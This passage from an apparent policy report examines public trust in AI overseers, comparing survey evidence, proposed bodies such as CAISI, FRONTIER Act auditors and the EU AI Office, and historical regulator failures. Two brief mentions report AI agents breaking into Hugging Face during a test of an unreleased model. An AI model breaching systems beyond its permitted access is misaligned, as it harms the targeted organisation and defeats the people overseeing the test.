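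The researchers interpret this as support for cooperative forms of oversight, but managing and operating a system is a different job from overseeing it. Airlines, for example, operate aircraft, and government inspectors check them. A passenger who wants this arrangement would tell a pollster that private firms should operate aircraft, without meaning that airlines should inspect themselves. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording because they thought people would find it less abstract than a question about governance, and because some proposals would let only approved organisations run the most capable models. The wording still leaves us unsure what the answers show about people's views on oversight.

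The survey's answer options add to the confusion. "No oversight necessary" does not answer a question about who should operate something. Some respondents may have read "multinational partnership" as an alliance of multinational companies, and others may have picked a public-private partnership because it sounded like companies doing the work under government supervision.

The meaning of "none of the above" is also unclear. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion or preferring not to answer, and some of their results fit this. People who cared less about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose it, as one would expect if they had little interest in the subject. But it could also mean that the respondent trusts nobody on the list. With other factors held constant, each extra point of concern for monitoring reduced the odds of choosing private firms rather than "none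 of the above" by about 9%. Some people who chose "none of the above" therefore probably cared about oversight and disliked the candidates. A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished them from people with no opinion.

People more concerned about monitoring were also more likely to support international arrangements. Each extra point of concern was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above." People more worried about Chinese leadership in AI tended instead to support the US government and private firms. Americans who want strong oversight may be open to an international body, but a politician who presents AI as a race with China would probably make it harder to win support for one.

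### Answering to citizens or experts

The people who operate an AI system may also need to answer to someone. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 978 people on a Chinese survey platform to imagine that a city's social security office used an AI system to calculate their welfare payment. The researchers varied who had to explain the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and who supervised them (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant read three versions and rated how fair the arrangement was, how much they trusted it and whether they accepted the decision.

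Participants trusted the arrangement 0.30 points more on a seven-point scale when officials, rather than developers, had to explain the decision. They also preferred supervision by citizens to supervision by experts (by 0.18 points) or political leaders (by 0.12 points). The researchers had expected participants to prefer experts.

These effects are small. If one randomly chosen person read about citizen supervisors and another about experts, the first would report more trust only about 54% of the time. Nothing went wrong with the payment in the scenario, and people might care much more about who is in charge after a scandal.

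The low standing of experts in China contrasts with American surveys, in which people trusted independent experts more than any other group. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese citizens see experts as close to the government and as sharing its preference for efficiency over ethics. If so, people value experts partly for their independence, and an AI agency would gain little by hiring professors whom the public considers loyal to the government.

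Whom people want as overseers may also depend on the subject. Citizens know a good deal about living on a welfare payment and can recognise an unfair one, but they know much less about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The same participants might well have preferred experts to supervise a test of a model's hacking skill.

### Openness and power in international bodies

None of these three AI studies varied secrecy, so they can't show whether people would accept an overseer that works in secret. Dellmuth and Tallberg's (2022) experiment on international organisations, *Effects of Institutional Legitimation in International Organizations on Popular Legitimacy*, comes closer. In May 2019, they showed Americans and Germans pairs of imaginary organisations whose purposes, powers, procedures and results varied at random. They measured perceived legitimacy by asking how much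 confidence people had in each organisation, from 1 to 9, which slightly blurs the distinction between legitimacy and trust.

*Communication about Authority and Purpose*, a later book chapter on the same experiment, reports the effects on confidence among respondents who passed an attention check.

| Difference between organisations | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say, instead of only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |
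| Decision-making is public instead of confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| All countries benefit equally, instead of some benefiting more | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| It solves most important problems instead of few | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| It has extensive power over countries instead of limited power | −0.22 | −0.18 |

All three sources of legitimacy that Scharpf and Schmidt identified mattered here. Giving citizens a say had the largest effect, which is a problem for an international AI agency. Scharpf thought the conditions for this kind of legitimacy, which he called input legitimacy, were weak or missing beyond the nation state, and it is hard to see how eight billion people could have a real say in such an agency's decisions.

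Openness came next, ahead of solving problems. This result looks more encouraging than the mixed findings from experiments on openness and trust, but respondents saw only a brief statement that decision-making was public. They did not read any minutes or learn of any failures. The experiment also compared public organisations only with confidential ones, and had no version that left openness unmentioned. The difference could therefore reflect a dislike of secrecy more than an attraction to openness, as Schmidt's argument would predict.

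People had less confidence in an organisation with extensive power. An AI overseer that could stop a release might face the same difficulty, although the experiment concerned power over countries, and people may more readily accept power over companies. Openness could make up for the lost confidence. In the American results, an open organisation with extensive power would get about 0.24 points more confidence than a confidential one with limited power (0.46 for openness minus 0.22 for extensive power).

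Changing every feature from its least popular version to its most popular raised predicted confidence substantially, from about 4.3 to 6 among Americans and from 4.2 to 5.9 among Germans. No single feature had a dramatic effect on opinion, and predicted confidence in even the ideal organisation was well below the maximum.

Researchers could easily add secrecy to an experiment on AI oversight. Each proposal could describe a body that publishes its test results, shows them only to independent experts, or classifies them, with or without giving a security reason. Comparing participants' choices would show how much acceptance a government loses by classifying its test results, and how much of it a security reason or review by independent experts can restore.

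### Would a distrustful public reject any overseer?

Most people trust neither AI companies nor the government to deal with AI. A pessimist might argue that no oversight body can win acceptance, because any overseer has to come from one or the other and people will not accept a body from an institution they distrust. Sargent and colleagues make the milder claim that even a technically sound system may meet resistance if the public distrusts the institutions that run it.

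Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the government. In Pew's survey, 59% doubted the companies and 67% the government, so between 26% (59 + 67 − 100) and 59% must have doubted both. If the two attitudes were unrelated, the share would be about 40%. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government and trust in technology companies tend to go together, so the true share is probably above 40%, though not necessarily a majority. In many other countries, most people trust their government to regulate AI.

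Overseers may not all have to come from a company or the government. Americans trust independent experts more than either, and many of RAND's respondents chose a partnership. But a government or the industry will usually have to appoint and pay the experts, and a pessimist could reasonably argue that people will distrust them once they find out who pays.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people with little trust in their government wanted AI regulation almost as much as everyone else, so the weakest step in the argument is the claim that people reject whatever a distrusted institution sets up. Even the least popular combination, national rules written by companies to promote innovation, had a predicted rating of about 4.5 out of 7, slightly better than neutral. This average may hide a minority who reject everything. Dellmuth and Tallberg also found that an organisation's features had much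 the same effect on people with high and low confidence in their own government, so distrustful people also responded to better design.

The best evidence for pessimism about a new overseer is the popularity of "none of the above" in RAND's survey, which asked whom people trusted most to run advanced AI. If most of the respondents who chose that answer meant that they trusted nobody, many people would oppose a new overseer from the start. But the survey did not ask whether they would accept an inspector they did not fully trust, as people routinely accept tax inspectors.

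These studies cannot show how people would react to an unwelcome decision by a real AI overseer, because respondents can support a proposal in a survey without losing access to a model they use for work. Tyler's research gives some reason to think that people would accept such a decision more readily if the procedure were fair, but nobody seems to have tested this with users of a blocked model.

How much distrust matters also depends on what the overseer needs from the public. Grudging acceptance is enough to delay a release, which only requires that developers comply and the public not revolt. But the overseer needs people to believe it if it wants to reassure them that a model is safe or persuade them to stop using an unsafe one. For example, someone who distrusts the NSA may accept its right to test a model and still ignore its verdict.

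## Independence and the oversight bodies now proposed

Americans say in polls that they trust independent experts more than companies or officials, and almost every proposal for overseeing AI promises independence. That promise means little unless it specifies what the overseer is independent of. CAISI takes no money from AI companies, but it largely stopped publishing in June because White House officials told it to. Officials would find it harder to silence a private auditor, but the developer that hired the auditor could replace it.

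### Five questions about an overseer

An oversight body is independent to the extent that it can reach and report its findings without control by anyone who stands to gain or lose from them. Five questions give a fair idea of how independent a body is.

1. Who appoints it? A director whom a minister can dismiss at will has a strong reason not to embarrass the minister.
2. Who pays it? It matters less whose money it is than whether the payer can withhold it. Power companies pay most of the budget of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the law requires the fees, so a company can't stop paying after a bad inspection.
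3. What may it see? An inspector who sees only what the developer selects will rarely find anything the developer wanted to hide.
4. What may it publish? If the developer can veto a report, outsiders can't tell whether silence means a clean result or a bad one.
5. Can it stop a release? A body without this power can still raise the alarm, but someone else has to act.

Independence, expertise and neutrality are separate qualities that are easily confused. A retired judge may have no ties to AI developers but be unable to tell a good safety test from a bad one. A campaign group that wants to ban advanced AI is independent of the companies and may know a great deal, but it isn't neutral. An engineer who left OpenAI last month may be expert and fair, but she isn't independent if she still holds shares in the company.

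Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to keep competitors out. Capture seldom requires bribery, because officials depend on companies for information, some hope to work for them later, and after years of meetings they can come to see the industry's problems as their own. The public hardly notices most of the officials' decisions.

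Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. It also favours the large developers that have seen the White House's testing framework, and smaller companies are unhappy about this, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). That advantage doesn't prove capture.

### Eight bodies compared

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July they turned its provisions on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table is based on that later text and describes the situation as of early December.

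| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | What the public gets | Can it stop a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share | Little since June | No | Operating, without a permanent head |
| Classified review under Executive Order 14409 | Officials chosen by the president | Taxpayers | Models that developers volunteer | No report required | Not under the order itself | Operating under secret rules |
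| Auditors in the Great American AI Act, now the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from firms with a federal licence | The developer | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed | A summary and a redacted report | No, but the Commerce Secretary could | House bill, under revision |
| Evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, from firms on a federal register | The developer | Company information, on a continuing basis | Developers' reports on new models | No, but a federal judge could | Never introduced; Anthropic is revising it |
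| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Whatever the developer shows them | Whatever the developer chooses | No | Signed in September; not legally binding |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share | Part of its findings | No | Operating |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Documents and models it can demand by law | Findings, minus confidential material | Yes, within the EU | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
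| International agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate | Member governments | Member governments | What each country opens to inspectors | Summary conclusions | No | Does not exist |

Only the EU combines compulsory access with the power to take a model off the market. Under its AI Act, the Commission can test a general-purpose model, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. The British institute and CAISI depend on developers' cooperation, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases under CAISI's May agreements. In June, however, the US government held back models by other means.

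An international agency has been proposed but not created. The closest thing is the "Paris call for AI safety and security", whose signatories include Canada, France, four other countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments have not signed, and that nobody has settled how to enforce the promises.

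None of the eight gives ordinary citizens a direct part in choosing the overseers, although Dellmuth and Tallberg found that giving citizens a say increased confidence in international bodies more than any other feature they tested. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that would have the public oversee companies rather than just offer opinions. Rose works at IBM, and the idea has not yet been developed in detail.

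The White House accord of 29 September, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, does worst on the five questions. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that the companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside assessor, and a committee of independent directors to review the results. The companies may choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The document sets no penalties, according to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*.

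AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. The committee of directors is the most useful part, because directors can overrule a chief executive. But they owe their legal duties mainly to the company and its shareholders rather than to bystanders whom a model harms.

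### Who chooses the auditor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require AI developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years to each retain a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would report to the department and the developer at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on what it could see. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If a federal or state attorney general thought the developer had redacted too much, the department could read the full version and decide whether it had.

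To get a licence, a firm would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if it approved a model with inadequate safeguards. But the developer would still choose and pay the licensed firm. For a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety rules, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result. It has no such ban for the licensed firms and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations.

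Even an auditor on a fixed fee wants to keep its clients. Only a handful of companies would meet the bill's thresholds, so an auditor with three of them would lose about a third of its income if one left. A well-known example of where this can lead is Arthur Andersen, which earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and consulting, and approved accounts that turned out to be false. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another of the bill's provisions as reflecting the lesson of finance. That provision requires Congress's own watchdog to report every year on whether the AI auditors are still independent.

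Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. For a randomly selected group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

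The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment mattered by itself. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's safety, so a lenient AI auditor would probably be harder to catch. The FRONTIER Act does include one of the Gujarat reforms, since the Commerce Department could order a fresh assessment to check an auditor's findings. The department could adopt the others by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. This would remove most of the developers' influence but increase the department's.

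Anthropic's draft bill is weaker on this point. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been showing it to members of Congress. The draft turned the proposals that Anthropic (2026) had published in June into legal language. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

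Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called licensing auditors the bare minimum, because unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. But he thought Anthropic's draft bill handled auditors' access to information better than the FRONTIER Act, and he credited the company with proposing more than its rivals had. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him along with harsher critics. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company was still working out how to prevent "evaluator shopping" and would soon propose requirements for evaluators.

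The FRONTIER Act would require even a well-chosen auditor to decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Tests can help to estimate the risk of a disaster, but they can't show how much risk a faster cure for cancer would justify. That is a value judgement, which technical experts have no special authority to make. The technical work is also unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a comparable plan from OpenAI because its audits and risk evaluations rely on methods that don't yet exist.

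The July bill also does little to establish the office that would license the auditors. It gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, whose post it creates in a single line among the definitions. The June draft gave the work to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay experts more than the usual federal salary, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes the same criticism.

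### Who can stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary judgement or 90 days on a full written finding. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. These rules are much better than the improvised shutdown of Anthropic's models in June. But the president can dismiss the Secretary at will, and the Secretary could act without the Under Secretary's agreement, so the decision would not be independent of politics.

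Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a federal judge, at the department's request. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that no other federal agency could halt a model by itself. A judge is more independent than a cabinet secretary, but courts can be slow. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that the department would have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino answered that Anthropic wanted both quick court action in an emergency and safeguards against abuse.

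Anthropic has an obvious interest because it lost the use of its best models for nearly three weeks in June, but that episode also shows that its worry is reasonable. An order that took effect at once and went before a judge within days would address most of both sides' concerns. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this than Anthropic's draft is.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore not have applied to the breach at Hugging Face, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

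The states could provide a further check. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general, who do not answer to the president, receive the auditors' reports and sue developers. But as introduced, it would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers in this area. Its sponsors are rewriting that clause to preserve stricter state laws, but they had not released new text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic also said it would narrow the parts of its draft that override state law.

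The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before the next one meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto normally takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a strong oversight law would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

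### What Americans say about these designs

Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults on 18 August who should be responsible for monitoring AI safety. A federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration came first, with only 23%. An industry coalition got 18%, an international board of industry experts 13%, and an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress 11%, while 20% were not sure.

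Together, the coalition and the association got 29%, more than the federal agency, and 47% among people who use AI every day. This is surprising given that many people in Verasight's survey thought industry-drafted rules mainly serve the companies. But the list of answers didn't include independent experts from outside the industry, the group that Americans trust most in other surveys. Someone who wanted experts in charge had to choose experts from the industry, a government body or "not sure".

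Company fees provide nearly half of the FDA's budget, so it is less clearly independent of industry than the question suggests. Respondents who chose it presumably wanted an agency that can keep a dangerous product off the market. CAISI can't do that, though respondents might easily mistake it for an agency that can.

Just Capital also found that 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. 55% of respondents said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, and 51% said it would increase their trust in AI companies, but most of these people said "a little", and only 17% and 18%, respectively, said "a lot". Respondents were guessing how they would feel, and the question didn't specify who would do the evaluation. Many of them might be disappointed by a pause in which companies evaluated their own models.

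The survey used a non-random online sample. Just Capital, a non-profit that promotes responsible business, sells companies a service for comparing their disclosures with public expectations. It therefore benefits from the idea that companies can earn trust by changing their conduct.

Support for a federal agency looks stronger when pollsters don't offer alternatives. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a July survey found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test of developers' models. The article's summary names no sponsor and gives no percentages, so the finding deserves little weight by itself. The finding is compatible with Just Capital's result, since people can welcome a proposed agency and still disagree about which overseer would be best.

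### Two regulators remade after a loss of trust

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own scientists, accused it of playing down the dangers. In 1965 it had decided not to publish an updated study suggesting that a severe reactor accident could be far deadlier than it had previously estimated. The papers came out only in 1973, after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to a different agency.

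The split did not obviously restore trust. Much of the NRC's staff came from the old commission, and in March 1979, four years after it opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators. In polls, support for building nuclear plants fell after the accident, and in the 1980s opponents outnumbered supporters. The polls measured opinion of nuclear power, not of the regulator, and people might have been angrier if the old commission had still been in charge.

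Britain's Ministry of Agriculture had a similar double role, looking after both farmers and food safety, when BSE, or "mad cow disease", spread through British cattle in the late 1980s. Ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people, and about 178 Britons have since died of the human form. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake and that the public had felt betrayed.

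The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. It answers to Parliament through health ministers instead of the farming ministry, its board meets in public, and the law lets it publish the advice it gives to ministers. In the agency's own recent surveys, roughly seven in ten people who know something about it say they trust it to do its job.

That is a good score, but there is no comparable figure for the old ministry. The epidemic was also fading by the time the agency opened, so trust might have recovered anyway. Ministers can also take back some of the independence they grant, as they did in 2010 when they moved nutrition policy in England from the agency to the health department.

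Separating oversight from promotion is still worthwhile, because officials who must make an industry grow have a reason to overlook its dangers, whatever the public thinks of them. Several of the AI bodies have both roles. The EU AI Office is supposed to help European AI companies grow as well as enforce the law. CAISI belongs to a department whose main job is to promote American business, and its new name begins with the words "Center for Advancing Innovation". The FRONTIER Act would give the head of the same department the power to stop a model.

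### The case against strict independence

Few people know how to test a frontier model well, and most of them work or have worked for AI developers. A rule against recent ties to any developer would exclude many of the best evaluators. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, praises the bill for drawing on the industry's specialists while requiring auditors to be independent of the companies they audit. This is a sensible compromise. A former Google researcher may be an excellent auditor of OpenAI, although she would still need to sell any shares whose value depends on the result.

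Outsiders also see little of how AI companies work. A tester who gets a finished model for two weeks can find out how it responds to prompts, but not whether the developer ignored warnings during training. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture have therefore announced "embedded evaluators", who would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic has also discussed pilot programmes with METR.

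Embedded evaluators would be allowed to see much more than most outsiders, but their appointment and pay would be less independent. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so a harsh report could hurt its own sales. Anthropic seems aware of the general problem, since it has indicated that the evaluators' funding may eventually come from a shared industry fund or a government-backed scheme.

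Inside access can go wrong, as it did in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that some of these employees had known of problems and not told the regulator. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

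Inspectors can have an insider's access without being on the company's payroll. Since the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear plants. They work there every day and can go almost anywhere, and the commission normally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An AI agency could copy this if it could recruit the people. It would probably have to pay them several times a normal federal salary, and even then some would leave for the companies they had inspected.

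## How public distrust reaches policy, and when it does not

Public distrust changes policy only when it changes what people with power do. Most Americans have doubted AI companies since at least 2024, but Congress has not provided the law or the budget that a federal AI agency with its own inspectors would need.

Public distrust can reach policy in four ways. Voters can approve a ballot measure or replace a politician. Politicians who fear the voters can change their positions before an election. Regulators and judges can act on complaints and lawsuits. Companies can change their conduct to protect their reputations, even if no law requires it.

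Distrust of AI companies is so common that almost any new AI rule will coincide with it, and this overlap is weak evidence that distrust caused the rule. The table lists stronger evidence, along with other causes that could lead to the same decision.

| Route | Evidence that distrust mattered | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and ballot measures | People who distrust the companies vote differently from otherwise similar people who don't | Electricity bills, party loyalty, the economy |
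| Politicians' anticipation | A politician drops a long-held position after opinion turns and before the vote | New information, pressure from donors |
| Regulators and courts | Cases begin with public complaints, or internal papers cite public concern | An accident, an official's own convictions |
| Companies | A company makes a costly change after its reputation falls | Pressure from staff, fear of lawsuits |

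### "Government is bad, but business is worse"

In May 2026, 58% of registered voters favoured more federal regulation of AI, but 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). At least 41% therefore held both views (58 + 83 − 100). Veleonis and its polling partner advise clients on public opinion, so they benefit if companies worry about it. However, Pew also found low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

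*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) offers an explanation, at the level of whole economies, for why people want more rules even from a body they distrust. In its mathematical model, some people are "civic" and never harm others for profit, while the rest are "uncivic". Anyone can start a business, which produces between 0 and 1 unit of goods, with an average of half a unit. Uncivic owners pollute or sell dangerous products, and each causes damage worth more than half a unit.

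In this model, voters decide whether to let everyone start a business or require permission from officials. The officials come from the same population as the voters and cannot tell which owners are civic. A civic official refuses everyone, because the average business would do more harm than good. An uncivic official admits anyone who pays a bribe, and earns the most by charging half a unit. Civic owners refuse to pay, and uncivic owners can afford the bribe only if they produce more than half a unit.

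If α is the civic share of the population and *e* is the damage an uncivic owner does, the net benefit to society is 1/2 − (1 − α)*e* without regulation and (1 − α)²(3/4 − *e*)/2 with it. The table shows the results when the damage is 1 unit.

| Civic share | Net benefit without regulation | Net benefit with regulation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.50 | −0.125 | Regulation |
| 40% | −0.10 | −0.045 | Regulation |
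| 50% | 0.00 | −0.031 | No regulation |
| 80% | 0.30 | −0.005 | No regulation |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 | No regulation |

In the top row everybody is uncivic, including the officials. Without regulation, every business opens, produces half a unit on average and does 1 unit of damage, so society loses 0.5 per person. With regulation, half of the owners cannot afford the bribe. The other half produce 0.75 units on average and still do 1 unit of damage, so society loses 0.25 on each of them, or 0.125 per person. Corrupt officials are therefore better than none, because they keep out half of the harmful businesses. A complete ban on private business would be better still, because society would lose nothing. This is why people in such a society want even more government control, although they know that officials take bribes.

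The model also implies that distrust and regulation sustain each other. Regulation lets uncivic people collect bribes, which makes being civic less attractive, and a less civic society needs more regulation. One country can therefore get stuck with little trust and many rules, while another has a lot of trust and few rules.

Aghion and his colleagues compared up to 57 countries, measuring distrust mainly by the share of people who said one can't be too careful in dealing with others. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps needed to open a business, but only 11% of the variation in how rigid employment rules were. The relationship generally held after they allowed for income, education and population, but not when they looked only at poor countries.

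Aghion and colleagues found the same tendency among individuals. In a 2006 survey of 28,000 people in 28 formerly communist countries, those who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, about twice the effect of being unemployed. People who distrusted the government were also more likely to prefer one, which is the puzzle the model was meant to explain. But they concede that cause and effect are hard to separate, because most things that influence trust may also influence regulation directly.

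The American poll fits the theory but does not test whether people who distrust AI companies more also want more regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no such relationship in their seven countries. Aghion and his colleagues mostly measured trust in strangers, and they studied rules about prices or opening a shop, which are quite different from safety tests. Support for AI regulation is also so widespread that distrust may have little room to increase it. The theory explains fairly well why Americans who distrust Congress still ask it for rules, but it explains less convincingly why they want rules for AI.

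### The votes on data centers

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted directly on 41 local measures about data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 cases, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The political scientist Barbara Trish reported in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026) that the restrictions won by an average of 49 percentage points, or roughly 75% to 25%. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a project was already under way and local leaders warned that restrictions would cost revenue.

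Citizens started more than half of the measures put to voters, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article also cites an opposition group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

It is harder to tell whether people were voting against AI companies or against higher electricity bills. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed a data center in their community. When the researchers asked for reasons in people's own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. These local harms came up about four times as often as broad distrust of AI and its industry, which only 13% expressed.

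These answers probably understate the role of distrust. Technology companies had promised, in a "ratepayer protection pledge", to pay for the electricity their data centers need. A resident who believed the promise would worry less about her bills, so some of the worry about bills may come from distrust. In the Veleonis poll, 33% would oppose a nearby project whatever its details, which suggests that a guarantee about prices would not win them over, though some of them may object to noise rather than distrust the companies.

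Opinions about AI and data centers are also correlated. Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Distrust of AI may lead people to oppose data centers, but a noisy data center next door could also turn someone against AI. An experiment could separate these causes by describing the same data center to every participant while varying whether a frontier developer or a hospital group would use it, and whether the law would protect residents from higher bills.

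Secrecy contributed more directly in some places. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026), published in Boondoggle, a newsletter that criticises corporate subsidies, lists bans on non-disclosure agreements among the policies that followed the revolt. These agreements can prevent local officials from telling residents who is behind a project. Unlike a cap on electricity use, a ban on them responds to secrecy itself.

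The votes may change less than one would expect from the margins. Most importantly, none of these measures lets anyone inspect an AI model. Many apply only to data centers above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, and state law often protects projects already approved. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans nationwide had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The National Law Review article adds that existing data centers may earn higher rents because they will face fewer new competitors.

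### Politicians who moved before the vote

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that before the election he announced the state would stop issuing new permits for data centers. This is good evidence of anticipation, because as the backlash grew, Abbott reversed a position he had recently championed and moved toward what voters wanted. An advocacy group then found that the state was still issuing some permits. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and beat him.

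Public opinion does not always determine policy. Maine's legislature passed a pause on data center construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState (2026), a company that tracks state laws.

Some candidates have also disappointed their donors. Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light regulation of AI, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds nevertheless publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. He may have been following the voters, though he may also have believed in the rules.

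### The Federal Trade Commission and the courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. In September 2026 it confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI poses to consumers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the FTC planned to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR. An FTC official told Reuters that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had been concerned about the companies before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the attack made the matter more urgent.

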